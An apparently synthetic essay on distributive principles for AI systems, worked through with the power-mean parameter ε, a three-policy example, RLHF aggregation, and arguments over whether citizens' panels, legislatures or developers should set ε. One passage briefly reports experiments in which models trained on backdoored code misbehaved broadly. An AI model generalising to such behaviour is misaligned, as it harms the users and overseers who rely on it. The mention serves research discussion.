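# Deliberative assemblies choosing distributive principles for AI systems

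## Distributive principles, the parameter that separates them, and citizens' panels

When an AI system serves many people, its developers can usually train it in more than one way, and the versions differ in whom they help. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends weekly automated voice messages about maternal and child health. Its health workers can also telephone a limited number of participants each week, and an algorithm assigns those calls. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of assigning them and showed that each spread the benefit differently across age groups and levels of education. Similarly, the developer of a general-purpose assistant can spend the next round of training on users whom the assistant already serves well or on users whom it serves badly, for whom improvements may be harder to make.

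A distributive principle is a rule for ranking outcomes by how benefits are distributed among people. Each principle sets how much extra weight a gain receives when it goes to someone worse off. One proposal is to let a deliberative assembly choose this weight. A deliberative assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually drawn by lottery, who study a question and discuss it before answering. Governments have used such groups for decades, and since 2023 several AI developers have consulted the public about chatbots in related ways, but none of them appears to have tried the proposal by asking a panel how much extra weight the worse-off should receive.

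AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, but people hold competing moral views. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task is therefore to find fair processes for deciding which values to encode, rather than to identify the true moral theory. A citizens' panel is one candidate for such a process, and judging it requires some idea of what the panel would be choosing.

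### The power mean

A welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's benefits into one score, which then ranks the outcomes. Much of the machine-learning literature relies on a single family of these formulas, the power mean. Take n people with benefits u₁ to uₙ, all positive numbers on a common scale. Their power mean is

W = ((u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p), where p = 1 − ε.

The calculation raises each person's benefit to the power p, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/p to return the score to the original scale. If everybody receives 40, the score is 40 whatever p is. At p = 0 the exponent 1/p is undefined, so the score is the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of all n benefits). Some authors write the formula with p and others with the inequality-aversion parameter ε, which rises as p falls.

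The parameter ε sets the exchange rate between gains to different people. If one person has twice the benefit of another, a small gain to the worse-off person counts 2^ε times as much as an equal gain to the better-off one: the same at ε = 0, double at ε = 1, four times as much at ε = 2 and 32 times as much at ε = 5. In general, a small gain to a person with benefit v counts (u/v)^ε times as much as an equal gain to a person with benefit u. This follows from differentiating W, because the effect on W of a small gain to one person is proportional to that person's benefit raised to the power −ε.

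The family is popular partly because of a uniqueness result. Kim and colleagues note that it is the only class of welfare functions that meets several basic conditions together, including that a gain to someone does not lower the score, that swapping two people's positions does not change the score, and that the unit of measurement does not affect the ranking. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) cites a similar result for a weighted version, in which some people count for more regardless of how well off they are. Values of ε between the extremes still need a scale with a meaningful zero, as a table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) implies.

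At ε = 0 the score is the plain average and the ranking is utilitarian, so ten extra points count the same whoever receives them. The best-known argument for setting ε to 0 is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates for AI training. Its premises are that both individual and social preferences over risky prospects satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that social preferences treat people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that social welfare is the sum of individual utilities. Anyone who wants a positive ε must reject one of these premises or deny that the benefits in the formula are utilities in Harsanyi's sense.

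For any positive, finite ε, the ranking is prioritarian. Gains to the worse-off carry extra weight, but a gain to anyone still raises the score. Ranking by W gives the same order as summing u^(1−ε)/(1−ε) over everyone (or log u when ε = 1), so each person's contribution to the sum depends only on their own level, not on the gap to others.

As ε grows without bound, the score approaches the smallest benefit in the group, and the rule becomes maximin, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does. *Optimal Voting* (2026) labels this case "egalitarian or Rawlsian", after the political philosopher John Rawls. The family also extends below ε = 0, toward a rule that counts only the best-off person, though hardly anyone defends negative values of ε.

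In the power-mean literature, "egalitarian" usually means maximin, but among philosophers it describes someone who values equality itself. These views can lead to different judgments. Suppose one person has 90 and another 10, and a change cuts the first person to 10 while giving the second nothing. A philosophical egalitarian can hold that this is better in one respect, since the gap has closed, and still think it bad overall. The power-mean score falls at every finite ε and stays at 10 in the maximin limit, so no value of ε reflects any improvement. Other egalitarians care about whether people relate to one another as equals, without domination or contempt, which a list of benefits doesn't show. An organizer who recorded a panel's support for equality in either of these senses as "high ε" would misread it.

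### Three policies for two people

Suppose two people use a system, and its developer is choosing among three policies. A policy is a rule for how the system acts in each situation. Policy A gives the first person 90 and the second 10. Policy B gives them 60 and 30. Policy C gives each of them 35.

At ε = 0 the scores are averages. A scores (90 + 10)/2 = 50, B scores (60 + 30)/2 = 45 and C scores 35, so A comes first. At ε = 1 the scores are geometric means. A scores √(90 × 10) = 30, B scores √(60 × 30) ≈ 42.4 and C scores √(35 × 35) = 35, so B comes first and A drops to last. As ε approaches infinity, each score approaches the smaller number in its pair, which is 10 for A, 30 for B and 35 for C, so C comes first.

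| ε | A (90, 10) | B (60, 30) | C (35, 35) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 50 | 45 | 35 | A |
| 0.5 | 40 | 43.7 | 35 | B |
| 1 | 30 | 42.4 | 35 | B |
| 2 | 18 | 40 | 35 | B |
| 5 | 11.9 | 35.1 | 35 | B |
| 10 | 10.8 | 32.4 | 35 | C |
| no upper bound (maximin) | 10 | 30 | 35 | C |

A ranks first until ε reaches about 0.3, B from there to about 5.1, and C above that. The move from B to C requires much more inequality aversion because it gives the second person less for each point the first person loses. Moving from A to B takes 30 points from the first person and gives the second 20, so even slight inequality aversion justifies it. Moving from B to C takes 25 points from the first person and gives the second only 5.

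When ε is at most 1, a large enough gain to the better-off person can make up for any loss to the worse-off person that leaves them a positive benefit. When ε is above 1, some losses are too large for any gain to make up. At ε = 2, for instance, policy B scores 40. If a change cut the second person's benefit from 30 to below 20, the score would fall below 40 even if the first person's benefit rose to a billion. A panel that endorsed ε = 2 would also be endorsing this less visible consequence.

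### Choosing a principle, a range or an exact value

A panel could name a principle without setting ε. In the example, the utilitarian principle selects A and maximin selects C. The natural compromise is a prioritarian principle, which gives priority to the worse-off without ignoring anyone, but the policy it selects depends on which positive, finite value ε takes. It selects A when ε is 0.2, B when ε is 1, and C when ε is 6. If the panel agreed only on a prioritarian principle, the developer could still choose any of the three policies.

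Members can sometimes choose a policy by agreeing only on a range for ε. If they agree that ε lies between 0.5 and 3, policy B follows, so those who favor 0.7 and those who favor 2 support the same policy. They do not need to discuss numbers, since researchers can infer ε from people's choices among cases. Near a boundary, a small difference in ε can change the policy. Going from ε = 0.29 to ε = 0.30 replaces A with B and triples what the second person gets.

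Kim and colleagues have the most useful evidence on how many ranges matter in a real system. Their algorithm starts at a very low p, finds the best policy there, and searches upward for the point where that policy may no longer come within a set fraction of the best attainable score. It then finds a new policy at that point and repeats the search until p = 1. They tested it on the ARMMAN health calls, simulated aid after a natural disaster, and a simulated taxi service. In each case, ten or fewer policies covered the span from maximin to utilitarian almost perfectly. For the health calls, one policy reached 92% of the best attainable score at every p they tested, and two policies reached 98%. For disaster aid, one policy reached only 71%, and two reached 90%.

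A short menu like that, showing how each policy affects each group, would let people choose a policy without ever seeing the parameter. Kim and colleagues had decision-makers such as health-program staff in mind, but using the menu with a citizens' panel does not seem like a large further step.

The exact value of ε matters when the options form a continuum. Suppose a developer can divide a fixed amount of training effort between two equally large groups of users in any proportion, and each unit of effort produces twice as much benefit in the first group. Maximizing the power mean then gives the first group 2^(1/ε) times the benefit of the second: four times as much at ε = 0.5, twice as much at ε = 1, and about 1.15 times as much at ε = 5. Because each ε has a different best division, a panel that specified only a range would leave the developer to choose within it.

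### Where the choice enters AI training

The parameter applies most directly to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed learning a separate reward for each group of people and combining the rewards with an explicit welfare function: utilitarian, Nash (the geometric mean, ε = 1) or maximin, which they call egalitarian.

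Their example has three possible answers, labelled X, Y and Z here. Half the population values them at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half at 0, ½ and 1. If the developer pools everyone's comparisons, each answer beats each of the others exactly half the time, so the reward model has no basis for picking Y, the compromise. Averaging the two groups' rewards doesn't help either, because every answer averages ½. Nash or maximin aggregation selects Y, which gives both halves ½.

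Pooling is nonetheless the standard practice, and it amounts to a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under idealized conditions a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This rule favors broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. It doesn't correspond to any value of ε, because it counts preferences and ignores how much anyone gains. A developer who uses it has still resolved the disagreement in a particular way, probably without thinking of it as a decision about distribution.

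Technical convenience also favors ε = 0. Gabriel observed that reinforcement learning, which maximizes total reward over time, fits theories such as utilitarianism more easily than theories built on rights or on everyone having enough. Objectives with other values of ε can also be maximized, but Kim and colleagues note that this takes specialized algorithms. Changing the chosen value later may also be difficult. *Projection Optimization* (2025) points out that a natural way of combining several rewards requires retraining the whole model whenever the aggregation changes, and offers a method that avoids this.

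In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) had small groups of people in Britain write down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 candidate consensus statements, and a reward model predicted how far each member would agree with each one. The system then chose the statement with the highest power mean of predicted agreement. Because it applied this welfare function only after the statements were written, anyone running the system could change ε without retraining the model. When the team compared welfare functions, however, they found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement.

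Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, applied the parameter earlier, when deciding whose feedback to collect. In their experiments, a language model guesses most of the preference labels for simulated users, and the budget covers true labels for only 20% of the comparisons. Their method requests each true label where it adds most to a welfare score computed from how accurately the data represent each user. Raising ε from 0 to 6 increased accuracy for the worst-represented tenth of users by between 0.08 and 0.29 percentage points.

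That is very little, mostly because the scores were close to begin with. In one typical dataset the average user started at about 82% and the worst-represented tenth at about 77%. The method also adds a constant to every score, which brings the ratio between them closer to 1. Even at ε = 6, a gain to someone in the worst tenth counted for only about a quarter more than a gain to the average user. Doubling the fixed weight on a designated group had a far larger effect, raising that group's score by 9 to 10 points while lowering the average and the score of the worst-represented tenth. A fixed weight favors the designated group however well its members are doing, whereas ε favors whoever is behind at the time. When Ding and colleagues trained models on the resulting data, changing the welfare setting moved each accuracy measure by at most 0.13 points on the two datasets where they compared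 several settings.

The parameter ε can strongly affect which option is chosen when the feasible options differ sharply in who gains, as with disaster aid, but it has little effect when people are already similarly well off or when every candidate answer pleases mostly the same people. An organizer would want to know which case applies before asking citizens to deliberate about ε for a weekend.

Developers steer the most widely used language models largely through written principles, and these contain no ε. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic writes on its website that the text "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Among the values a model has to weigh, it lists equal and fair treatment of all individuals, protection of vulnerable groups, and societal benefits from innovation and progress. The list is "in no particular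 order" and has no weights. Read as a distributive principle, it is roughly prioritarian and would not rule out A, B or C in the two-person example.

Some passages come closer to a rule. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them at once. A request may be so dangerous that Claude should refuse it even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while a low-harm request may deserve help even if most senders mean ill. This approach weighs the size and likelihood of harm against the benefit to everyone else. It resembles adding up benefits and harms at ε = 0, although Anthropic does not describe it that way, and a separate passage gives potential harms more weight when the people involved are vulnerable.

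Short principles can be harder to interpret. One training instruction from Anthropic (2023) is to choose the response most in line with "universal human equality and treating everyone equally well". This can be read as favoring policy C, where both people do equally well, or policy A, since a utilitarian also treats people equally by counting each person's points the same.

OpenAI trains its models toward a comparable document, the Model Spec, and evaluates them against it. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that more intelligent models will still need such a text, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs between values to make. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution is itself made by combining many people's views about principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

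Language models show distributive tendencies even when nobody gives them an explicit rule. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports that when models allocated resources, limiting the length of their responses made the allocations more utilitarian, with lower fairness and higher returns. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on matched scenarios about dividing indivisible goods. They found that the models tended to prefer stricter fairness constraints than the people did, and that the models were sensitive to how the information was framed. The two results point in different directions, perhaps because dividing resources for a return is a different task from judging whether a division is fair. Whatever the reason, a developer who specifies no rule should not expect a model to have one stable ε.

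### Three formats for consulting citizens

Organizers of a citizens' assembly select its members by lottery, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear from and question experts and advocates, often over several weekends, and discuss the issue in small groups with facilitators. They then agree on recommendations by consensus or vote. An assembly could therefore give a developer a single collective answer, such as a range of ε with the reasons for it.

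A deliberative poll also begins with a random, representative sample, but it ends without a collective decision. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the method in the late 1980s. Participants answer a questionnaire, receive briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts, and then answer a questionnaire again, so that researchers can see how their opinions have changed. Democracy Technologies, an online publication, observed a deliberative poll that Meta ran with Stanford in October 2023. More than 800 people in four countries received a 50-page information pack. They met online in groups of 8 to 12 for two sessions of about three hours, and each session ended with questions to a panel of six experts. Software moderated the groups and cut off each contribution at 45 seconds.

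A deliberative poll produces individual answers, so a poll about ε would return a spread of views. Someone, possibly the developer, would still need a rule, such as taking the median, to turn that spread into one setting.

Public constitution-drafting requires less of each participant. An organizer recruits a sample of the public, or opens a website to anyone, and invites people to submit short statements about how an AI model should behave. Participants vote on one another's statements, typically with little briefing and no discussion. The organizer then edits the most widely supported statements into principles for training. Because the result is a list of sentences, this format is better suited to choosing a principle than to choosing a range or a number.

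The method of counting votes can itself involve a distributive choice. One common score, group-aware consensus, sorts voters into opinion groups and multiplies a statement's estimated approval rates across the groups. This ranks statements exactly as the geometric mean does, which is the power mean at ε = 1 with each group counted once, whatever its size. With two groups, statement A, with 90% approval in one and 10% in the other, scores 0.09. Statement B, with 60% and 30%, scores 0.18, and statement C, with 35% in both, scores about 0.12. The order is B, C, A, as in the ε = 1 row of the table. The organizer made this distributive choice by selecting the score before anyone voted.

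## Who should choose: citizens' panels, legislatures or developers

Panels of ordinary citizens, elected legislatures with their agencies, and AI developers each have a serious claim to decide how much extra weight an AI system gives the worse-off. The arguments for these claims are mostly about AI governance in general, so they need adapting to the parameter ε, and some don't fit it well.

### Citizens' panels

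Gabriel prefers a fair process to a search for the true moral theory because even someone who found it could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reasoning. People can reasonably disagree about value, which Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Training a powerful AI system on that theory would impose it on everyone who rejected it, and Gabriel warns that this could lead to a form of domination. He therefore looks for principles that people could accept as fair even while they disagree about morality.

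One possible source of principles is the values that different cultures already share, with human rights as the leading candidate, but these values settle little about distribution. Gabriel notes that rights against harm have wide support, while rights to goods and services, which would bear more directly on ε, have much less. People who agree that AI should be "fair" may also disagree about whether fairness covers only how a system treats them or also who gains from it.

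Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Gabriel suggests, tentatively, that they would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and would lean toward egalitarian or prioritarian principles. Experiments with real groups can test this prediction.

Gabriel also considers voting, discussion and civic engagement. These add legitimacy, because only a public process can show that people have actually endorsed a principle that philosophers argue is justified. Gabriel thinks AI systems that make decisions on a national or international scale may need that endorsement, but he does not say that a panel drawn by lottery should supply it. *Democratising AI* (2023) comes closer to that view, arguing that a representative sample that deliberates and makes the final recommendations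 has a stronger claim to democratic legitimacy than a process that relies on stakeholders or open participation.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, defend public participation even where it does not improve the outcome. In their view, developers can relate to affected people as equals only by listening to them and taking what they say seriously. Part of their evidence is an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) on an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Participants did not think the algorithm fairer after its rules were explained, but they did after they could try out other divisions, discuss them and depart from its recommendation, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as a sign that people value having a voice, but acknowledge that participants may instead have discovered that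 the division was already the best available. Either way, members of an assembly on ε would probably get more from trying out different values and seeing who gains than from a lecture on the formula.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. They discuss how fast companies should develop the most advanced AI, but not how a model should distribute benefits.

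Landemore and Tang describe two races, one inside the other. Laboratories hesitate to slow down because they fear their rivals, and the American and Chinese governments hesitate because they fear each other. They compare both races to a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat for days, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag and settles for a hare only after losing confidence in the others, so the remedy is to assure hunters that the others will stay rather than to force them to stay.

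Assurance requires a way to verify that everyone keeps to the agreed pace, and a witness all sides trust. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access to their systems, which partly meets the need for verification. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators whom the laboratories engage, and whose risk thresholds the laboratories set, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want the independent assembly to provide that reassurance.

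This reasoning does not carry over to ε very well. A developer who adopts a higher ε alone still improves the system for its own worst-off users, whereas a hunter who stays at the post alone catches nothing. Developers therefore do not need to move together or have a witness reassure them, and different systems could reasonably use different values. If spending on well-served, well-paying users is more profitable whatever rivals do, the situation is not a stag hunt. Assurance would not help then, because a developer would have a reason to abandon a high ε even if it were certain that its competitors would keep theirs.

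There are still other reasons to want an independent body to choose. Neither developers nor governments are impartial judges, because a developer choosing ε is deciding how much to spend on people who may bring in little revenue, and a government might favor its own citizens over users abroad. Outside verification is also useful, because users cannot easily tell whether a trained model reflects the weight its developer announced.

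Independence takes time to arrange, though. A month before the joint proposal, Landemore had argued in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the only plausible way to consult the world quickly was through the AI companies, because only they can reach hundreds of millions of people in the same week. Chatbots would ask people what they want from AI and produce a draft statement within months. Participants would then deliberate with one another online. Local and national assemblies would follow, feeding into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore suggests that the United Nations convene the global assembly so that the companies don't end up owning the process.

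Landemore concedes that a draft based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, and that AI models are not neutral summarizers. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* in which the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. Reporting results by region, as she suggests, would help in choosing ε, since it would show whether people in different places want different amounts of priority for the worse-off. But the questions she proposes concern what AI is for, what it should never do and who should govern it, and even clear answers to all of them could leave ε undecided.

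Other critics object that panels leave out politics. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, complains that many people in AI would like democracy without politics, and that some want democratic tools to make AI legitimate without any real accountability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* connects AI laboratories' funding of research on democracy with academic enthusiasm for lotteries and deliberation. The criticism applies with some force to the choice of ε. Parties, unions and charities fight openly over how much a society should do for its worst-off members, and continue after a decision is made, whereas a panel disbands and cannot make a developer follow its answer.

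### Elected legislatures and existing institutions

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has made a prominent case for relying on the institutions that democracies already have. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reconstruct one of his main arguments, which runs roughly as follows:

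1. Participation is costly. It takes money and time, and it may lead to less well-informed decisions.
2. Its supporters therefore have to justify the cost. They could do so by showing that AI exercises coercive power, has pervasive effects on people's lives and involves people in systems of cooperation.
3. AI does not meet these conditions. It coerces people only in sectors that were already coercive, such as government and the courts. The pervasive effects come from underlying social structures. AI neither creates nor extends systems of cooperation.
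4. The call for participation therefore rests on weak grounds.

The argument leaves a citizens' panel with little to do in choosing ε. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes how American public agencies use AI systems to determine which families receive food assistance and which children the state removes from their homes. These systems exercise state power, but a legislature can change the laws the agencies act under, so a body with democratic authority over ε already exists. By contrast, a commercial chatbot's users can switch to another if they dislike how its developer spends the training budget, so the developer's choice of ε seems to need no democratic approval.

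Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts have built it into their work. This holds even if no single application coerces anyone in a new way. They also argue that no one can separate the effects of AI from those of the society around it. Designers build values into a system, for instance when they define what counts as "fair", and the system then reinforces those values.

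The second point applies closely to ε, because choosing ε is one way of defining what counts as fair. The first point is not enough to justify panels, because people cannot opt out of the banking system either, and the usual remedy there is legislation. Maas and Moreno Inglés do not contest the premise about cooperation, though it may be the weakest premise here. A general-purpose assistant depends on the writing and feedback of many people, and ε helps determine how much each of them gets back.

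One of Himmelreich's four further objections is that participation is redundant because it overlaps with existing governance. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that legislation leaves many important choices open. A law allowing only generative AI systems that watermark their output would not mean that a democracy had decided that companies may replace translators with such systems. Similarly, a law against discrimination does not settle whether a developer should set ε to 0.5 or 5. They accept that where a legitimate law specifically permits or forbids something, no further democratic decision is necessary, at least in principle. A legislature could therefore make a panel unnecessary by legislating on ε. Legislators make comparable judgments when they set tax rates and benefit levels, but a statute detailed enough to set ε for a chatbot seems very unlikely.

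Another objection, from Himmelreich, is that the most marginalized people "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part, which distorts the process. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants. They would also focus participation on governance rather than design, because design demands more intellectual work from participants and gives them less control. Choosing ε is closer to governance than to design. A small, paid panel with one question to answer also avoids much of the expense that worries Himmelreich, who is criticizing participation by many people in many decisions.

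He also calls broad participation morally myopic, because it creates popular oversights and moral problems of its own, and he doubts that it is the right kind of response to injustice. A panel that chose ε = 0 because most of its members were already well served would illustrate both concerns. An organizer could reduce the risk by letting the panel choose only within limits that protect everyone's basic interests, but somebody else would have to set those limits.

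Maas and Moreno Inglés report that Himmelreich favors a deliberative approach to AI governance, and his own proposal is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* argues that participatory governance has become very good at documenting what communities say without letting it constrain institutional power. This counts against simply trusting an existing agency with ε, and it supports Himmelreich's preference for reforming the agency over adding another consultation to it. In the wider dispute over democratizing AI, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight common arguments against it as misconceptions but accept that it may have drawbacks.

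### Whether a small panel has a mandate

Voters choose their legislators and can remove them, but nobody outside a citizens' panel has authorized its members to decide anything or can vote them out. On this objection, a hundred people could study ε carefully, reach a sensible conclusion and still have no right to bind the millions who did not take part.

Wielinga and Buijsman note that people may more readily accept representatives they elected, but that representatives drawn by lottery may resemble them more closely. They offer no solution to this dilemma and point out that any system of representation faces it. *Democratising AI* does not resolve it either, because it compares a representative sample with open and stakeholder participation, not with a parliament. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that democratic institutions and laws are better placed than participation to settle some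 values and norms.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and helped write Claude's constitution, takes a similar view. Speaking for himself at Yale Law School in March 2026, he called the ordinary process of passing laws the "most battle-tested" expression of the democratic will and a much better place to look for it than a focus group or a set of experts (Carlsmith, 2026). He did not discuss citizens' assemblies, which involve more learning and discussion than focus groups, but the mandate objection applies to both.

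Defenders of panels have two good replies. The first is that no legislature has a mandate from everyone a widely used AI system affects. Carlsmith himself says that even full involvement by American democracy would not be enough, because the system affects lives all over the world. An assembly could draw members from many countries, although each country would then have very few. The second is that the realistic alternative to a panel is often the developer's own staff, who have no mandate from the public either, so a panel may be an improvement even if it is not equal to a parliament.

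A panel can also advise an elected body, which then makes the decision and is accountable for it. This largely resolves the objection where a legislature or public agency is responsible for the AI system, but not where the panel advises only a company.

### Developers and specialists

Gabriel wants a fair public process, but one of his points supports leaving ε to developers. He questions the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem of alignment first and load whatever values people want later. How engineers build a system may affect which values it can hold. A panel that chose ε without knowing about the training method might choose something the developer could not implement, or something whose meaning changed during implementation.

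If a panel supplied only a number for ε, engineers could reverse its decision by adjusting the scale used to measure benefits, perhaps without noticing. In the earlier example, policy B (60 and 30) beat policy A (90 and 10) at ε = 1. Suppose engineers measure benefits from a zero point 100 points lower, so that every score rises by 100. Policy A becomes 190 and 110, and policy B becomes 160 and 130. Their geometric means are now about 144.6 and 144.2, so A comes first, although neither the panel's ε nor anyone's situation has changed. The constant that Ding and colleagues add to every score is an adjustment of this kind.

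Carlsmith argues that a large company may spread decisions about a model's behavior across many teams, whereas writing a constitution makes someone look at all of the model's commitments at once and notice where they conflict. A panel considering distribution alone could not do this. Training can also have effects far from its target. In experiments he mentions, models trained on code with malicious backdoors went on to behave badly in many unrelated ways. One hypothesis is that the models inferred what kind of person would write such code and took on that character. Similarly, a model trained to give the worse-off heavy priority when allocating resources might start arguing for redistribution when users ask about tax policy, where Anthropic wants Claude to be politically neutral. This is speculation, but the people who train the model are best placed to look for such a side effect.

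Carlsmith is wary of strict rules in general. He argues that turning moral common sense into explicit rules often loses part of what people understood without them, and that a model that follows the rules can do worse than one that uses its judgment. A numerical value of ε is an unusually explicit rule. He recommends explaining the reasons for an instruction and adding examples where the verdict matters. A developer who works this way might learn more from a panel's verdicts on particular cases, and its reasons for them, than from a number.

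Developers can also revise their choices faster than an assembly can meet, by rewording a constitution, training a model on it and seeing what happens. How much work a revision takes depends on how the model relates to the text, and Carlsmith distinguishes two possibilities. A model could treat its constitution as law and ask in each case what the document requires. If an assembly amended the document, the model's behavior should change with it. Alternatively, the constitution could guide the formation of the model's character. The model would then resemble an adult whose values do not automatically change when the parents who instilled them change their minds. Anthropic currently trains Claude in the second way, so an assembly's new decision on distribution would have no effect until the company trained the model again. Claude also interprets the constitution when it helps to generate the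 training data, which adds another step between an assembly's words and the model's behavior.

Carlsmith still does not conclude that developers should have the final say. He describes current practice as making quick choices based on scant and often non-public evidence, and he considers this unacceptable for such an important technology. He fears that power will concentrate in AI companies, among other places. He is nearly as worried about a government having sole control, and wants several institutions to check one another.

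Two of the remedies Carlsmith discusses work less well for ε than for other settings. Users can adjust many features of a model to suit themselves, but they can't set ε, the exchange rate between their own benefit and other people's. Competition would let people choose a company whose approach they prefer, but Carlsmith counts only three or four leading companies, and the users whom a system serves worst may be the least able to switch.

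Outside critics focus on consent. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, objects that small groups often make the rules for AI behavior behind closed doors, though those rules affect millions of people. Lawfare has observed that an AI constitution, unlike a legal one, does not come from a democratic process that signals the consent of the governed, and that no independent body settles disputes about its meaning. The technical arguments concern how to carry out a distributive choice, so these objections do not refute them. But knowing how to train a model for ε = 2 gives an engineer no special insight into whether the worse-off deserve that much priority. Gabriel makes the general point that facts about what people do or believe cannot by themselves settle what anyone ought to do.

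### Dividing the questions between assemblies and experts

*The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, proposes that residents should have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and that experts should work within those limits. Residents need not set technical parameters. This division is hard to apply to ε, which is a technical parameter in the code but also expresses an objective. The zero point of the benefit scale looks even more technical and can matter just as much. It might be better for an assembly to judge consequences, by deciding which distributions of benefit it finds acceptable, and for specialists to find the scale, the value of ε and the training method that produce one of them.

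Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, because these questions require judgment about purposes and benefit from slow discussion. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate did this kind of work when it turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while considering who should carry the burden. Diagnosing a technical failure suits an assembly poorly because it requires specialist knowledge, speed and sometimes information too sensitive to circulate. In an emergency, officials or engineers must act at once, but an assembly can set limits on their actions in advance and judge afterwards whether they kept to them.

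For ε, this would mean consulting an assembly before training and again after the model had been in use for a while. At the first meeting, members would compare policies, agree on an acceptable range and record their reasons. Specialists would then choose a policy within that range and train the model. If an update left the worst-served users with less than before, the specialists would investigate, and they could restore the earlier version under a rule the assembly had already approved. At the second meeting, the same assembly or a newly drawn one would examine who had actually gained. This arrangement meets much of the demand for speed, since opinions about how much the worse-off deserve probably change more slowly than training methods.

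Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that a representative council select AI constitutions instead of drafting one. Some federal contracts would require models trained on the constitutions the council chose. Developers could still offer models trained to other standards, though large firms and nonprofits might prefer the approved models. Each candidate constitution could be more coherent because a single team could write it. The council's influence over distribution would depend on whether the candidates differed in how they treated the worse-off, which would be up to the teams that wrote them.

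### The bootstrapping problem

Before people can use a process to choose values, someone has to choose its rules. Gabriel raises this difficulty for voting on AI principles. People would first have to settle how to vote, in what forum, and whether to represent individuals or states. They could dispute those decisions too, and a vote to settle them would need its own rules, which could lead to a regress.

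In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design procedures for public participation. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) found that the program largely took for granted that participation should be scalable, concern a single model, take a single form, and aim to extract abstract principles on which a representative public could reach consensus. These assumptions are defensible, but they shape the result. A process that looks for abstract principles with wide support is more likely to produce "help those who are worse off" than a range for ε.

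An organizer of a panel on ε would have to decide whether to include people the system affects who never use it, which countries to draw members from, what counts as a benefit and which policies to present. The rule for combining answers can also change which policy is chosen. Suppose five members favor values of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 2. The median, 0.2, selects policy A, which gives the worse-off person 10, while the mean, 0.66, selects policy B, which gives that person 30. If the organizer requires consensus and the five cannot reach it, the developer's existing policy stays in place.

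Legislatures and developers face the same regress. Someone drew up the electoral law under which a legislature sits, and Carlsmith describes Anthropic's decisions about its constitution as the fairly informal work of a private company, with an organizational chart and final deciders. The regress is therefore no reason to prefer either of them to a panel. Landemore adds that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. However, that correction took a very long time and required lasting institutions that people could pressure to change. People cannot put that pressure on a panel that meets once and dissolves.

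Even without ending the regress, organizers can limit the damage by publishing their rules before the panel meets, letting members add policies to the list, and recalculating the result under other reasonable rules. If the median and the mean select the same policy, the choice between them does not affect the result. If they select different policies, as in the example, organizers can ask the members to resolve the disagreement instead of doing it for them.

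### Factual questions behind the disagreement

Evidence cannot resolve some of this disagreement. A person who believes that only elected bodies may decide for others will not change their mind on learning that a panel understood its task. Other parts of the disagreement depend on assumptions that researchers can check.

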